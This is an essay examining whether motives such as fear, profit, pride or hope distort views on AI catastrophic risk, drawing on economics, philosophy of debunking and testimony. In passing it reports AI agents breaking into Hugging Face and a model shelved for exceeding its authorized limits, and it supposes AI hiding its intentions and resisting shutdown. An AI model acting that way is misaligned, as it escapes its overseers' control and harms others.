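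The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, traces scientific fears of the end much further back than 1914, and to sources outside Christianity. The ancient Stoics thought that the solar system was unstable and that worlds regularly came to catastrophic ends. Seneca discussed this in a work on comets, and Schliesser thinks Seneca's readers made the stability of the solar system a major question as soon as Newton published his theory of gravity. The Stoics did not blame technology, so their fear isn't quite the kind that *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes. But it shows that people can come to expect an apocalypse by reasoning about nature, without borrowing the idea from the Bible. Schliesser still finds plenty of Christian ideas among today's environmentalists and in the philosophy that inspired much of the concern about AI.

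Worry about the stability of the solar system led to a century of new mathematics, which showed that the planets' orbits were more stable than people had feared, and the dread faded. Those who had worried were evidently able to respond to evidence. Schliesser doubts that fear of AI will fade in the same way. He expects AI systems to build their successors by steps that no human can follow in time to intervene, and he thinks no facts we are likely to discover could relieve the fear. That may be too pessimistic, because a reliable way of finding out what an AI system is trying to achieve would relieve much of the fear, though nobody knows whether researchers will find one.

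Films may shape expectations of catastrophe more than scripture does. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, think threats can have charisma, a term the sociologist Max Weber used for leaders whom people treat as if they had superhuman powers. People pay more attention to Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, than to climate change, just as they care a great deal about saving the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. When Elon Musk lectured Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, on superintelligence in 2023, a mention of Skynet introduced the subject. If people can worry only so much, as the psychologist Elke Weber has argued, a charismatic threat will draw some of their worry away from duller ones.

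Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic causes of increased worry, which are new evidence about the threat, from extrinsic causes, which are anything else, such as a film with charming actors. They accept that ChatGPT was a reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, but conjecture that some of the extra worry had extrinsic causes. By their definition, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an intrinsic cause, because it was evidence of what such systems will do.

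They openly decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, but without an estimate, nobody can say that we worry about it too much. They also observe that a film about climate change might bring our worry closer to the right level without giving us any evidence, and the same could be true of *Terminator*. Charisma also can't easily explain why experts disagree, since presumably most AI researchers, including the skeptics, know about Skynet.

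### People who have stopped saving for old age

All these explanations, except deliberate salesmanship, require that the people who are worried mean what they say. One way to check is to look at how they handle their own money. *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, by Victor Tangermann, cites a report in The Atlantic that Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement because, in his words, "I just don't expect the world to be around." The headline refers to "experts", but Soares is the only one the article describes as having stopped. The article also says that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects humanity to be gone by the time he retires, which overstates what he told the magazine.

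We should not expect most people who are concerned about superintelligence to follow Soares. Suppose a woman's working life and retirement will be equally long, her savings earn no interest, and she values a 1% rise in spending the same whether she is rich or poor. If *s* is her chance of living to enjoy her retirement, she does best to save a fraction *s* / (1 + *s*) of her income.

| Chance that AI kills her before she retires | Share of income she should save |
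|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

A woman who puts the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence at 10% should save almost as much as one who has never heard of it, so having a pension doesn't make her a hypocrite. Soares puts the chance above 90%, so he should save very little. His behaviour fits his stated view, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but not saving would also make sense for someone who expected AI to make everybody rich.

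### Betting against the market

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people worried about AI fail a different test, because they don't bet on the disaster they say they expect. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he quotes a reply from the journalist Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. Chivers also sees some chance that AI kills everyone, but then winning the bet would be pointless.

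Cowen answers that people worried about AI could keep their shares and also buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Someone could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and treat the money as an insurance premium. Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios would include a period of great alarm, well before everyone died, when they could sell the puts at a large profit. He suspects worried people don't buy them because "deep down" they sense that AI won't be so bad.

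The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that Cowen has misunderstood what people worried about AI expect. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful, and that there is then a significant chance of extinction. The first belief matters far more to an investor. Worried people have advised Yglesias to buy Nvidia shares, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They agree with the optimists on this question, and Yglesias argues that people who think AI is a bubble are the ones who should bet against the market. He does find it a little embarrassing for the worried that their view is not easier to tell apart from optimism.

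Shapira makes a related point with a valuation. In the notes to a podcast episode, Shapira reports that a "doomer" who adds up the future earnings he expects from American shares would pay about twenty times next year's earnings for them, which is roughly what they cost already. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If investors want a yearly return of *r*, earnings grow at a rate *g*, and there is a chance *h* each year that the world ends, then a share is worth roughly

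next year's earnings / (*r* + *h* − *g*).

With a required return of 8%, growth of 3% and no danger of extinction, a stock is worth twenty times earnings. If there is a 5% chance of extinction every year, or about 40% over a decade, but AI raises growth to 8%, the stock is still worth twenty times earnings. An investor who sees no danger and one who fears extinction could therefore agree on the price.

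Neither reply fully answers the argument about put options, since a person can expect a boom and still insure against a crash. Cowen's challenge is strong against people who expect a series of worsening disasters. It is weaker against those who expect AI systems to hide their intentions until they can win, because the market might not fall before the catastrophe.

Even for the first group, the test is weak because few people buy options for any reason. Suppose that 3% of those who sincerely fear AI would buy puts, compared with 1% of those who are only pretending. Learning that someone owns no puts would then multiply the odds that she is sincere by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, which barely changes them. Coxon's resignation is much stronger evidence of sincerity.

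Interest rates are a harder problem for the concerned. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that both hope and fear of AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have reason to borrow and spend now. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save. Either way, lenders would have to be offered more. In the simplest textbook model,

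real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *θ* × growth,

where *θ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and *θ* is 1, the rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 5%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11% with no danger at all.

Yet real rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or the market is badly wrong. The puzzle remained in March 2026, when Halperin discussed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. One possible explanation is that uncertainty about the future makes some people save more, which pushes rates down. Marginal Revolution's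 *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions whether we can treat economic growth as a single thing. Still, a heading in the notes to Shapira's episode is an admission that Cowen "has" him on interest rates.

Anyone who thinks the market is wrong could bet on higher interest rates, for example by shorting long-term government debt. At least one investor who expects an AI boom has said he does this with a small part of his money. But low rates reflect what lenders in general expect, and are hardly evidence of whether people who fear catastrophe are sincere. If low rates count against those people's view, it is because lenders may know better.

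People easily confuse sincerity with being right. In 1910, some people were afraid, no doubt sincerely, of what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet, but the passage did no harm. An arms dealer in the 1930s who predicted the bombing of cities only to sell more anti-aircraft guns would have been cynical, but his prediction would have been correct.

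## What besides evidence could lead people to dismiss the risk?

The cigarette makers of the 1950s profited from calm, unlike the arms dealer of the 1930s, who would have profited from fear. They promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes cancer, so that governments would have no good reason to regulate cigarettes. Other industries later used the same strategy over acid rain and global warming. Anyone who asks what people worried about superintelligence gain from their fear should also ask what skeptics and accelerationists gain from feeling safe.

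### Money and careers

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked whether skepticism about AI risk might be used politically, as skepticism about the harms of tobacco was. He called skepticism "politicized" when people express it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. The definition depends on their purpose, so it can apply whether or not they believe what they say. ExxonMobil, for example, publicly cast doubt on climate science while its own scientists confirmed it.

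Baum saw several reasons why the strategy might work even better for AI. The companies could lose a lot from regulation, and they could quote plenty of sincere academic skeptics. Nobody can safely settle the question by building a superintelligence, since doing so might cause the catastrophe. Many of the people who know most about the technology are building it, which Baum compared to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where the public would look for an answer.

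But when Baum looked for politicized skepticism, he found only hints of it. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was polite. One skeptic had quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized. Of 45 projects then trying to build AGI, only two dismissed the risks. That was before anyone knew whether AGI would be profitable, and Baum expected companies to spread doubt mainly when they had profits to protect. He gave good reasons to watch for companies spreading doubt as the tobacco industry did, but no evidence that today's skeptics are part of such a campaign.

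The comparison with tobacco also has an important weakness. Cigarette makers cast doubt on strong existing evidence, but nobody has evidence of that quality about superintelligence. A company that tells legislators the experts disagree is therefore telling the truth, whatever its purpose.

Fear of losing funding has given computer scientists a subtler reason to play down superintelligence. Early AI research failed to deliver on its grand promises, and after a critical report in 1973 the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for the field. Researchers who remembered those years might well be wary of any talk of superhuman machines, hopeful or fearful, because another disappointment could lead to more cuts. Baum thought this pressure had already weakened by 2018, when AI was obviously useful.

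If money distorts people's beliefs about the danger, those who stand to gain most should tend to worry least. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that accelerationist arguments often come from extremely rich people and corporate lobbies with a financial interest in developing AI quickly. New Humanist mentions Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven regulation who has invested in AI companies including Palantir and OpenAI. But there are large exceptions. Dario Amodei runs one of the most valuable AI companies and puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. The academics in Severin Field's survey had much less at stake than he does, yet they were fairly inclined to think that people overstate the risk.

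If staff at AI companies are unusually calm about the risk, the reason may be that worried people are less likely to take jobs there, rather than that salaries changed anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe. If 10% of the worried ones and 30% of the others take jobs at AI companies, the companies will employ 50 worried researchers and 150 calm ones. Three-quarters of the staff will be calm, compared with half of the profession, although nobody has changed their opinion. To distinguish this from motivated reasoning, someone would have to ask the same people about the risk before and after they took the job.

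Employment can also affect what people say without affecting what they believe. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he said the company had acted very responsibly, so he may have been holding back mostly out of tact. We can't assume that employees who keep quiet about the risk think it is small.

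### Attachment to a life's work

Bengio began to worry about this risk late in his career, and he attributes the delay to something closer to pride than to greed. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and by mid-2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in five to twenty years.

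Bengio thinks most researchers want to see themselves as good people who do something useful for society. It hurts to think that their work might be very destructive, so they push the thought away or turn to reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

A January 2016 interview with Yoshua Bengio, published in MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), confirms part of this account. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes passages in which he complains of people who are "grossly overestimating the progress" in AI and who underestimate how much more science it needs. He did hold the reassuring belief, and he gave technical reasons for it. His memory is the only evidence we have that his self-image kept him from examining it.

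Hinton gives a simpler reason for his own delay. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he says he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and could be a worry for later. What he said in 2015 fits this account. A reporter for The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) overheard him talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society that year, and wrote that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When the reporter asked whether people could control such a system, Hinton answered that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He used almost the same argument in 2024 to explain why he was worried.

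Hinton had therefore accepted a central argument for the danger years before he raised the alarm, and it was mainly his forecast that changed. He once thought machines might take up to 50 years to outsmart people. By 2023, after seeing how far AI had come in five years, he thought it would take 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. That looks like an ordinary response to evidence. Attachment to his work may have made him slow to revise the forecast, but the known facts can be explained without it.

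A convert's account of his former self is weak evidence about other people. He has a reason to remember his old view as blindness, because otherwise he would have to explain how a sensible person could have held it. We also hear mainly from those who converted, because a researcher who examined his motives and remained a skeptic would have a much less interesting story to tell. Eliezer Yudkowsky's memory of flinching from the thought of extinction deserves some of the same caution.

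Attachment also doesn't easily explain why some people changed their minds and others did not. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work that led to modern AI, so pride gave all three a strong reason not to call it dangerous. Hinton and Bengio did so anyway, while LeCun still thinks the danger is close to zero.

Emotion can increase concern too. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says he didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in ten or twenty years. He later told Fortune (January 2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. Anyone who attributes his earlier calm to pride in his work could say the same of his new optimism. But he may have found a good solution, and we can only find out by examining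 the research.

### Denial, embarrassment and dislike

A contributor to the forum LessWrong describes five invented people who dismiss the risk for psychological reasons. One is a manager who hopes AI will pay for his family's future, and whose employer would not like him to call it a threat. Another is a scientist who copes with frightening things by denying that they exist. A young researcher hears two eminent speakers talk very confidently, skips her slides on existential risk, and afterwards tries to convince herself that they must know better. A podcast host can't picture how a catastrophe would happen. The last is a software developer who has met so many overwrought campaigners online that he no longer listens to any of them. The sketches are based on one person's observations and have not been tested experimentally, and the contributor grants that skeptics also have rational arguments.

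Michael Thaler's finding that people do not generally favour good news counts against the scientist in denial, probably the most popular of these explanations. The young researcher seems more typical. She could dismiss the risk to avoid looking foolish in front of people she admires, whether or not she wants AI to be safe. If this kind of pressure is common, the first prominent scientists to speak out should be unusually good at withstanding it. Hinton fits this prediction. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he was an atheist at a Christian school from the age of seven, and later spent years on neural networks while most computer scientists thought them hopeless. "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say," he said. He also warned that most ideas a person holds against everyone else turn out to be wrong, so his independence doesn't show that he is right about AI.

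One reader of the LessWrong sketches said he had found the arguments for doom convincing and had no coherent reply, but the conclusion "just sounded silly". He used to remind himself that people in the 1800s had expected electricity to raise the dead.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, has defended something like this reaction. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, says he thought we should doubt the standard assumptions of AI safety and be doubly skeptical of the extreme-sounding claims and policies they seem to lead to. This isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who reads a proof that one equals two should conclude that it contains a mistake, even if he can't find it. But a strange conclusion about the future is much less certain to be false than one about arithmetic, so it should make us check the argument more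 carefully. Cegłowski did argue against the assumptions themselves, and MIRI answered him point by point, whereas the embarrassed reader dismissed the conclusion as silly without checking the argument.

The developer who can't stand campaigners is judging the argument by its most irritating supporters. He too has a point, since people who are certain about the distant future are usually poor guides to it. But not all of the argument's supporters are certain. Hinton, for one, says it is crazy to be sure either that AI will take over or that everything will be fine.

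### Hope of a cure

Accelerationists hope for benefits from AI that most skeptics do not expect. If AI could soon cure cancer or slow ageing, a ten-year delay might mean that they or their parents die before the treatments arrive. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, has been unusually open about this, saying that he "selfishly" wants AI to develop fast enough for his parents, his friends and himself to benefit, and that he would accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" to speed it up. He also does not consider a violent takeover by AI a serious concern.

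Sevilla's hope is a good reason to accept some risk, leaving aside whether he should accept it on other people's behalf. It would be a bias only if it also made the risk seem smaller to him. His two statements are consistent with that, but equally consistent with his having judged the risk first and then decided it was worth taking. It would help to know what level of risk he would refuse. Someone who can name that level, and say what evidence would convince him the risk exceeded it, has at least kept his estimate of the danger separate from his wish for the cure.

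Bengio's reply to accelerationists in general is that even if AI quickly doubled our life expectancy, the bet would not be worth much if it came with a risk that we all die or lose our freedom. He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. As Bostrom's models showed, whether the bet is worth taking depends on the size of the risk, how fast research reduces it, and whose lives we count.

Some people with strong reasons to hope for a longer life have still warned about superintelligence. When The New Yorker profiled Bostrom in 2015, he wore an ankle band with contact details for Alcor, a company that will store his body in liquid nitrogen in case someone can one day revive him. Yet he had just published the best-known warning about superintelligence. He has since become more optimistic, which New Humanist attributes to the greater attention that society now pays to the risks. A skeptic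 might suspect that his age also plays a part, since he is now more than ten years older. But Hinton was 75 when he left Google to warn people about AI, and at that age he had more reason than most to hope that AI would soon bring cures.

### The belief that the world changes slowly

Some people dismiss the risk mainly because they expect AI to change things gradually, as most technologies have. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls AI an incremental step in a decades-long trend, the growing role of mathematics and data in modern life. It points out that discoveries credited to AI usually depended on scientists who had worked out how to put an old problem into a form that AI could handle. The computer scientist Michael Littman argued in 2015 that superhuman intelligence would require changes to the whole social and physical fabric of society, and that "changes like that take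 time". He compared designing safeguards now to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to Littman that even a gradual transition might take only ten or twenty years, which is not long to prepare for something so large. They add that safety research might take longer still, and that preparation should start before the danger is apparent. These are reasonable answers to people who want to put the work off, but they don't show that Littman was wrong about the pace. They also sort skeptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the thinking is mistaken. To their credit, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say they can't in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive.

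Expecting slow change may be a reasonable starting point rather than a bias. Suppose that one in fifty technologies predicted to start a new industrial revolution actually does so. Before looking at the details of the next candidate, a sensible person should give it odds of 1 to 49. If she then sees evidence that is ten times as likely for a transformative technology as for an ordinary one, her odds rise to 10 to 49, or about 17%. She would be right to think that the technology probably won't be transformative, but a 17% chance is far too high to ignore. A sound prior can therefore justify doubt about superintelligence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility.

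People worried about superintelligence like to tell stories about people who held this prior too firmly. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In October 2014, according to The New Yorker, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that could do so, and it captioned one image "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

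Such stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people rarely retell the ones in which a cautious expert was right. Early AI enthusiasts also made predictions that failed, which is partly why computer scientists came to expect slow progress. Poggio responded to the pizzas by saying that the system had merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. That may have been a fair distinction, or he may have been protecting his forecast. He seemed unsure himself, remarking that if human intelligence works the same way, then he was wrong, and asking, "How do you decide?" People who expect slow change can make that decision easier by writing down in advance which achievements would count against their view.

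Scientists' professional caution can also look like a belief in slow change. Bengio quotes Szilard's recollection of how he and Enrico Fermi differed in 1939, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Scientists learn to avoid claims they can't support, which serves them well when they write papers. But a scientist with Fermi's habits might sound like a skeptic in public while privately believing in a one-in-ten chance, which is high enough to count him among those concerned about the risk.

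### Building what one fears

Pride and profit might lead someone to overlook a danger, but some of the people building the most powerful AI say openly that it may kill us. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss inventors such as Thomas Midgley, who deluded themselves into thinking something dangerous was safe. They concede that many AI executives instead acknowledge the danger and talk about reconciling themselves to it.

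The usual defence of such people, which Anthropic has offered for its own work, is that careful developers should lead. If somebody will build superintelligence soon regardless, it is better for people who fear the most advanced systems to control them. Those people can study the dangers directly, show that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with some authority. If they quit, less careful rivals will take their place.

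Whether this works depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a reckless company leads and 20% if a careful one does, and a new, careful company has a one-in-three chance of overtaking the reckless one. Its entry lowers the overall risk from 30% to about 27%, but may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying adds one percentage point to the risk whoever leads, the company has still done some good, but if it adds five, the company has made things worse. Its founders have to estimate these effects themselves, with their fortunes and reputations depending on the answer, which makes their estimates very susceptible to motivated reasoning.

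The argument also requires founders to believe that they will make little difference to how fast AI develops but a large difference to how safe it is. These beliefs are hard to reconcile. Hinton has relied on the first. He told an interviewer that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't (Fortune, 2023). Two years later he estimated that without him things might have been delayed "a week or two", according to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He may well be right. But someone that easy to replace can't also claim that the world is safer because he took the job, unless he would do it quite differently from his replacement.

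Critics think such arguments are often rationalizations, meaning reasons people find after they have decided. Bengio says that because the future is so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. New Humanist notes that AI leaders seem to believe their own superintelligence would save humanity and their rivals' would destroy it. In 2016, Elon Musk warned that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and he now says that his own company can be trusted with superintelligence. If three companies race because each believes it is the most careful, at least two are mistaken.

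Hinton once came close to confirming the charge. At the Royal Society in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could offer the standard justifications, but that his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This is better evidence than the later recollection of someone who has changed their mind, since Hinton said it while he was still doing the work. But his love of discovery had evidently not hidden the danger from him, so the remark explains his actions rather than his beliefs. He was also a scientist talking about his own curiosity, so it is weak evidence about the executives who now make the argument for careful leadership.

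The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is mixed evidence on this question. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. By early September, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Later that month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it shelved the next version, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

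Pauses and shelved releases set a company back in a race, so they count against the idea that its talk of danger is entirely for show. But a company that worried only about lawsuits and regulators might also have paused after its agents attacked another firm. Continuing to race doesn't show that executives secretly think the danger is small, because someone who sincerely believed that a careful company should lead would race too. It would be more revealing if a company said in advance which test results would make it stop, got those results, and stayed stopped while its rivals pulled ahead.

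## Should motives count in the debate, and what happens when they are raised?

Suppose an AI company permanently stopped work after a bad test result, despite the great harm to itself, and this removed all doubt that its executives believed their own warnings. The only thing we would learn about the danger is that some well-placed people had seen something that scared them. That is evidence, because they know things outsiders don't, but it is only as reliable as their judgment, whereas anyone can check a published argument.

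### Explaining a mistake before finding one

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists accepted the ring structure because it explained how benzene behaves, and X-ray measurements later confirmed it.

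In an essay from the 1940s, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this fallacy "Bulverism", after its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be wrong. Lewis argued that the belief should be checked first. If a man claims to have plenty of money in the bank, the claim may be wishful thinking, but the way to find out is to go through his accounts. If the sums turn out wrong, it becomes interesting to ask why he got them wrong.

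"You only think AI will kill us because you read too much science fiction" and "You only think it won't because you own Nvidia shares" both attribute a belief to a motive without checking whether the belief is true. Andrew Ng has plenty of suspicions about the motives of people who raise alarm, but he prefers to argue about the issues, as Lewis recommended. Lewis also noticed that Bulverism is hard to stop once it starts. If hidden wishes discredit every belief they influence, they presumably also discredit the belief that hidden wishes are everywhere.

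Still, learning where a belief came from can sometimes rightly lower our confidence in it. Philosophers call an argument that a belief is unjustified because of its origin a debunking argument. According to Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), such an argument needs two premises. The first is that some process explains why the person holds the belief. The second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it has no connection with whether the belief is true. If both premises hold and the person has no other grounds, the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true by luck.

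Both premises hold for Nadia, the invented engineer who adopted her reading group's fears because she was lonely, but only because the example stipulates them. Accusers seldom establish even the first premise about real people. The best evidence that pride kept Yoshua Bengio calm about AI is his own memory, and most people accused of pride or greed have given no such testimony. The second premise can fail too. Working at an AI company may well change people's minds about the danger, but it also shows them what the systems do.

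Roger White argued in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that learning where a belief came from often gives less reason to doubt it than it seems to. For example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about language, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen had gone to Oxford and suspected that he would have rejected it if he had chosen Harvard. This gave him reason to doubt his belief, but much of that reason was that many able people at Harvard had studied the same question and disagreed. He could have known that without examining his own life.

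An engineer at Anthropic might realize that she would be much less worried about superintelligence if she had taken a job at Meta. She should take this seriously, mainly because capable people at Meta have seen similar evidence and are not very worried. She can then ask what they think she has got wrong, which is more useful than wondering how her employer has influenced her views.

### Witnesses and arguments

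Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a company's new AI model is dangerous, and then someone who tested it warns you that it is. How much you should change your estimate depends on how much more likely she would be to give that warning if the model were dangerous than if it were safe.

If she would warn with probability 0.9 when the model is dangerous and 0.3 when it is safe, her warning is three times as likely if the model is dangerous. Your odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Now suppose that a campaign group pays her for alarming reports, so that she would warn with probability 0.8 even if the model were safe. Her warning then multiplies your odds by only 1.125, which gives a probability of about 11%. She may be honest and even right, but her warning is very weak evidence because you would probably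 have heard it even if the model were safe.

A warning can also go against the witness's interests. The third row of this table describes a tester who expects to lose her job if she speaks out.

| The tester's position | Warns if model is dangerous | Warns if model is safe | Your estimate after a warning | Your estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain or lose | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
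| Rewarded for warning | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Punished for warning | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7.4% |

The third tester usually keeps quiet even about a dangerous model, so her silence is only weak evidence that a model is safe, but a warning from her is more informative than one from either of the others. Likewise, the silence of employees who could lose a fortune by speaking shouldn't reassure anyone much.

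Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill us all, seems to belong between the second and third rows. Big Technology points out that warnings like his may lead to pauses in building data centres and hurt AI companies' plans to sell shares to the public, so they would be "a massive failure" as marketing for those companies. But a whistleblower can benefit personally from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. Big Technology adds, correctly, that this doesn't invalidate the warnings. If such rewards become reliable enough, though, later warnings will deserve less weight than the first ones did.

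People who warn about AI need knowledge as well as honesty for their warnings to be good evidence. Talking Points Memo agrees with Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they imagine it coming. This is a better objection than the charge that they are trying to scare us. Someone sincere who couldn't tell a dangerous model from a safe one would warn equally often about both, so the warning would give you no reason to change your estimate of the risk. The objection is weaker against someone who reports what AI systems did in a test, because they know that subject.

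If the tester publishes her method and logs, and other people can repeat the test, they can check the result themselves, so her payment from the campaign group stops mattering. Similarly, the motives of someone making an argument don't matter if all its steps are in the open. For example, some argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. How good this argument is doesn't depend on whether the person making it is honest.

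Geoffrey Hinton's p(doom) of 10 to 20% is partly a summary of arguments that anyone can examine, but getting from those arguments to a number takes a good deal of judgment. Anyone who accepts the figure is therefore taking Hinton's word for it. It is reasonable to trust such an estimate less when the person giving it has something to gain, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the person's arguments.

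The division isn't exact, because even an open argument can leave things out. A good barrister can write a misleading speech in which every sentence is true. When somebody has a strong motive, we have reason to look for evidence they didn't mention or for another way to frame the question. Joe Carlsmith, for example, framed it as six steps to catastrophe, and Nate Soares framed it as three conditions for avoiding one. But we will only find more evidence and arguments, which we also have to judge on their merits.

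### When everyone's motives are bad

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. Someone who discovers that he has taken either pill should stop trusting his opinion and look the battle up, even if he took the second pill and happens to be right. If two friends took different pills and each exposes the other, they learn why they disagree but nothing new about Waterloo.

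If the worst accusations in the AI debate were all true, every concerned person's fear would come from loneliness and vanity, and every skeptic's calm would come from money and pride. We should then ignore what both groups believe. The question would still be open, but that wouldn't make the chance of catastrophe 50%. If the evidence that anyone can check supports a 10% chance, our estimate should be 10%.

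Dismissing only one side's testimony because of motives can mislead people, even if everything they learn about those motives is true. Suppose a reader thinks the probability of catastrophe is 10% and then hears two experts. One gives a warning that triples her odds of catastrophe, and the other gives a reassurance that divides them by three, so she ends up back at 10%. If she then learns that both experts are untrustworthy and ignores them, she is still at 10%. But if she investigates only the reassuring expert, finds that he owns shares in an AI company, and ignores his testimony alone, she moves to 25%. If she instead investigates only the other expert and ignores the warning, she drops to under 4%.

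### How people read their opponents

People do not judge motives even-handedly. In 2014, the psychologists Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges published five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. They asked participants how much each side in their conflict was motivated by love of its own group and how much by hatred of the other. Participants tended to say that their own side acted more out of love than hate, and their opponents more out of hate than love.

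The two sides can't both be right about this, although the studies don't show which judgments are wrong. People may be too harsh about their opponents or too kind to themselves. Among the Israelis, the pattern was associated with attitudes that make a conflict harder to end. In the final study, Waytz and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurately judging the other party's motives, and the bias shrank. People seem able to judge their opponents' motives more accurately when they have a reason to try.

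The pattern is easy to recognize in this debate, even though AI researchers are not at war and many people on opposite sides are friends. A safety researcher will probably say that she does her job to protect people, but she may say that others speed AI up for money. An accelerationist might say that he wants to cure diseases and that the safety researcher wants attention or control.

In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin, with Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, named a related problem the "bias blind spot". They gave Stanford students short descriptions of common biases and asked how susceptible they and other people were. The students thought themselves less susceptible than the average American. In another study, students compared themselves with their peers on various traits, and most rated themselves better. They then read that people tend to overrate themselves in this way. Of those who had put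 themselves above average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only about a quarter accepted that they might have flattered themselves.

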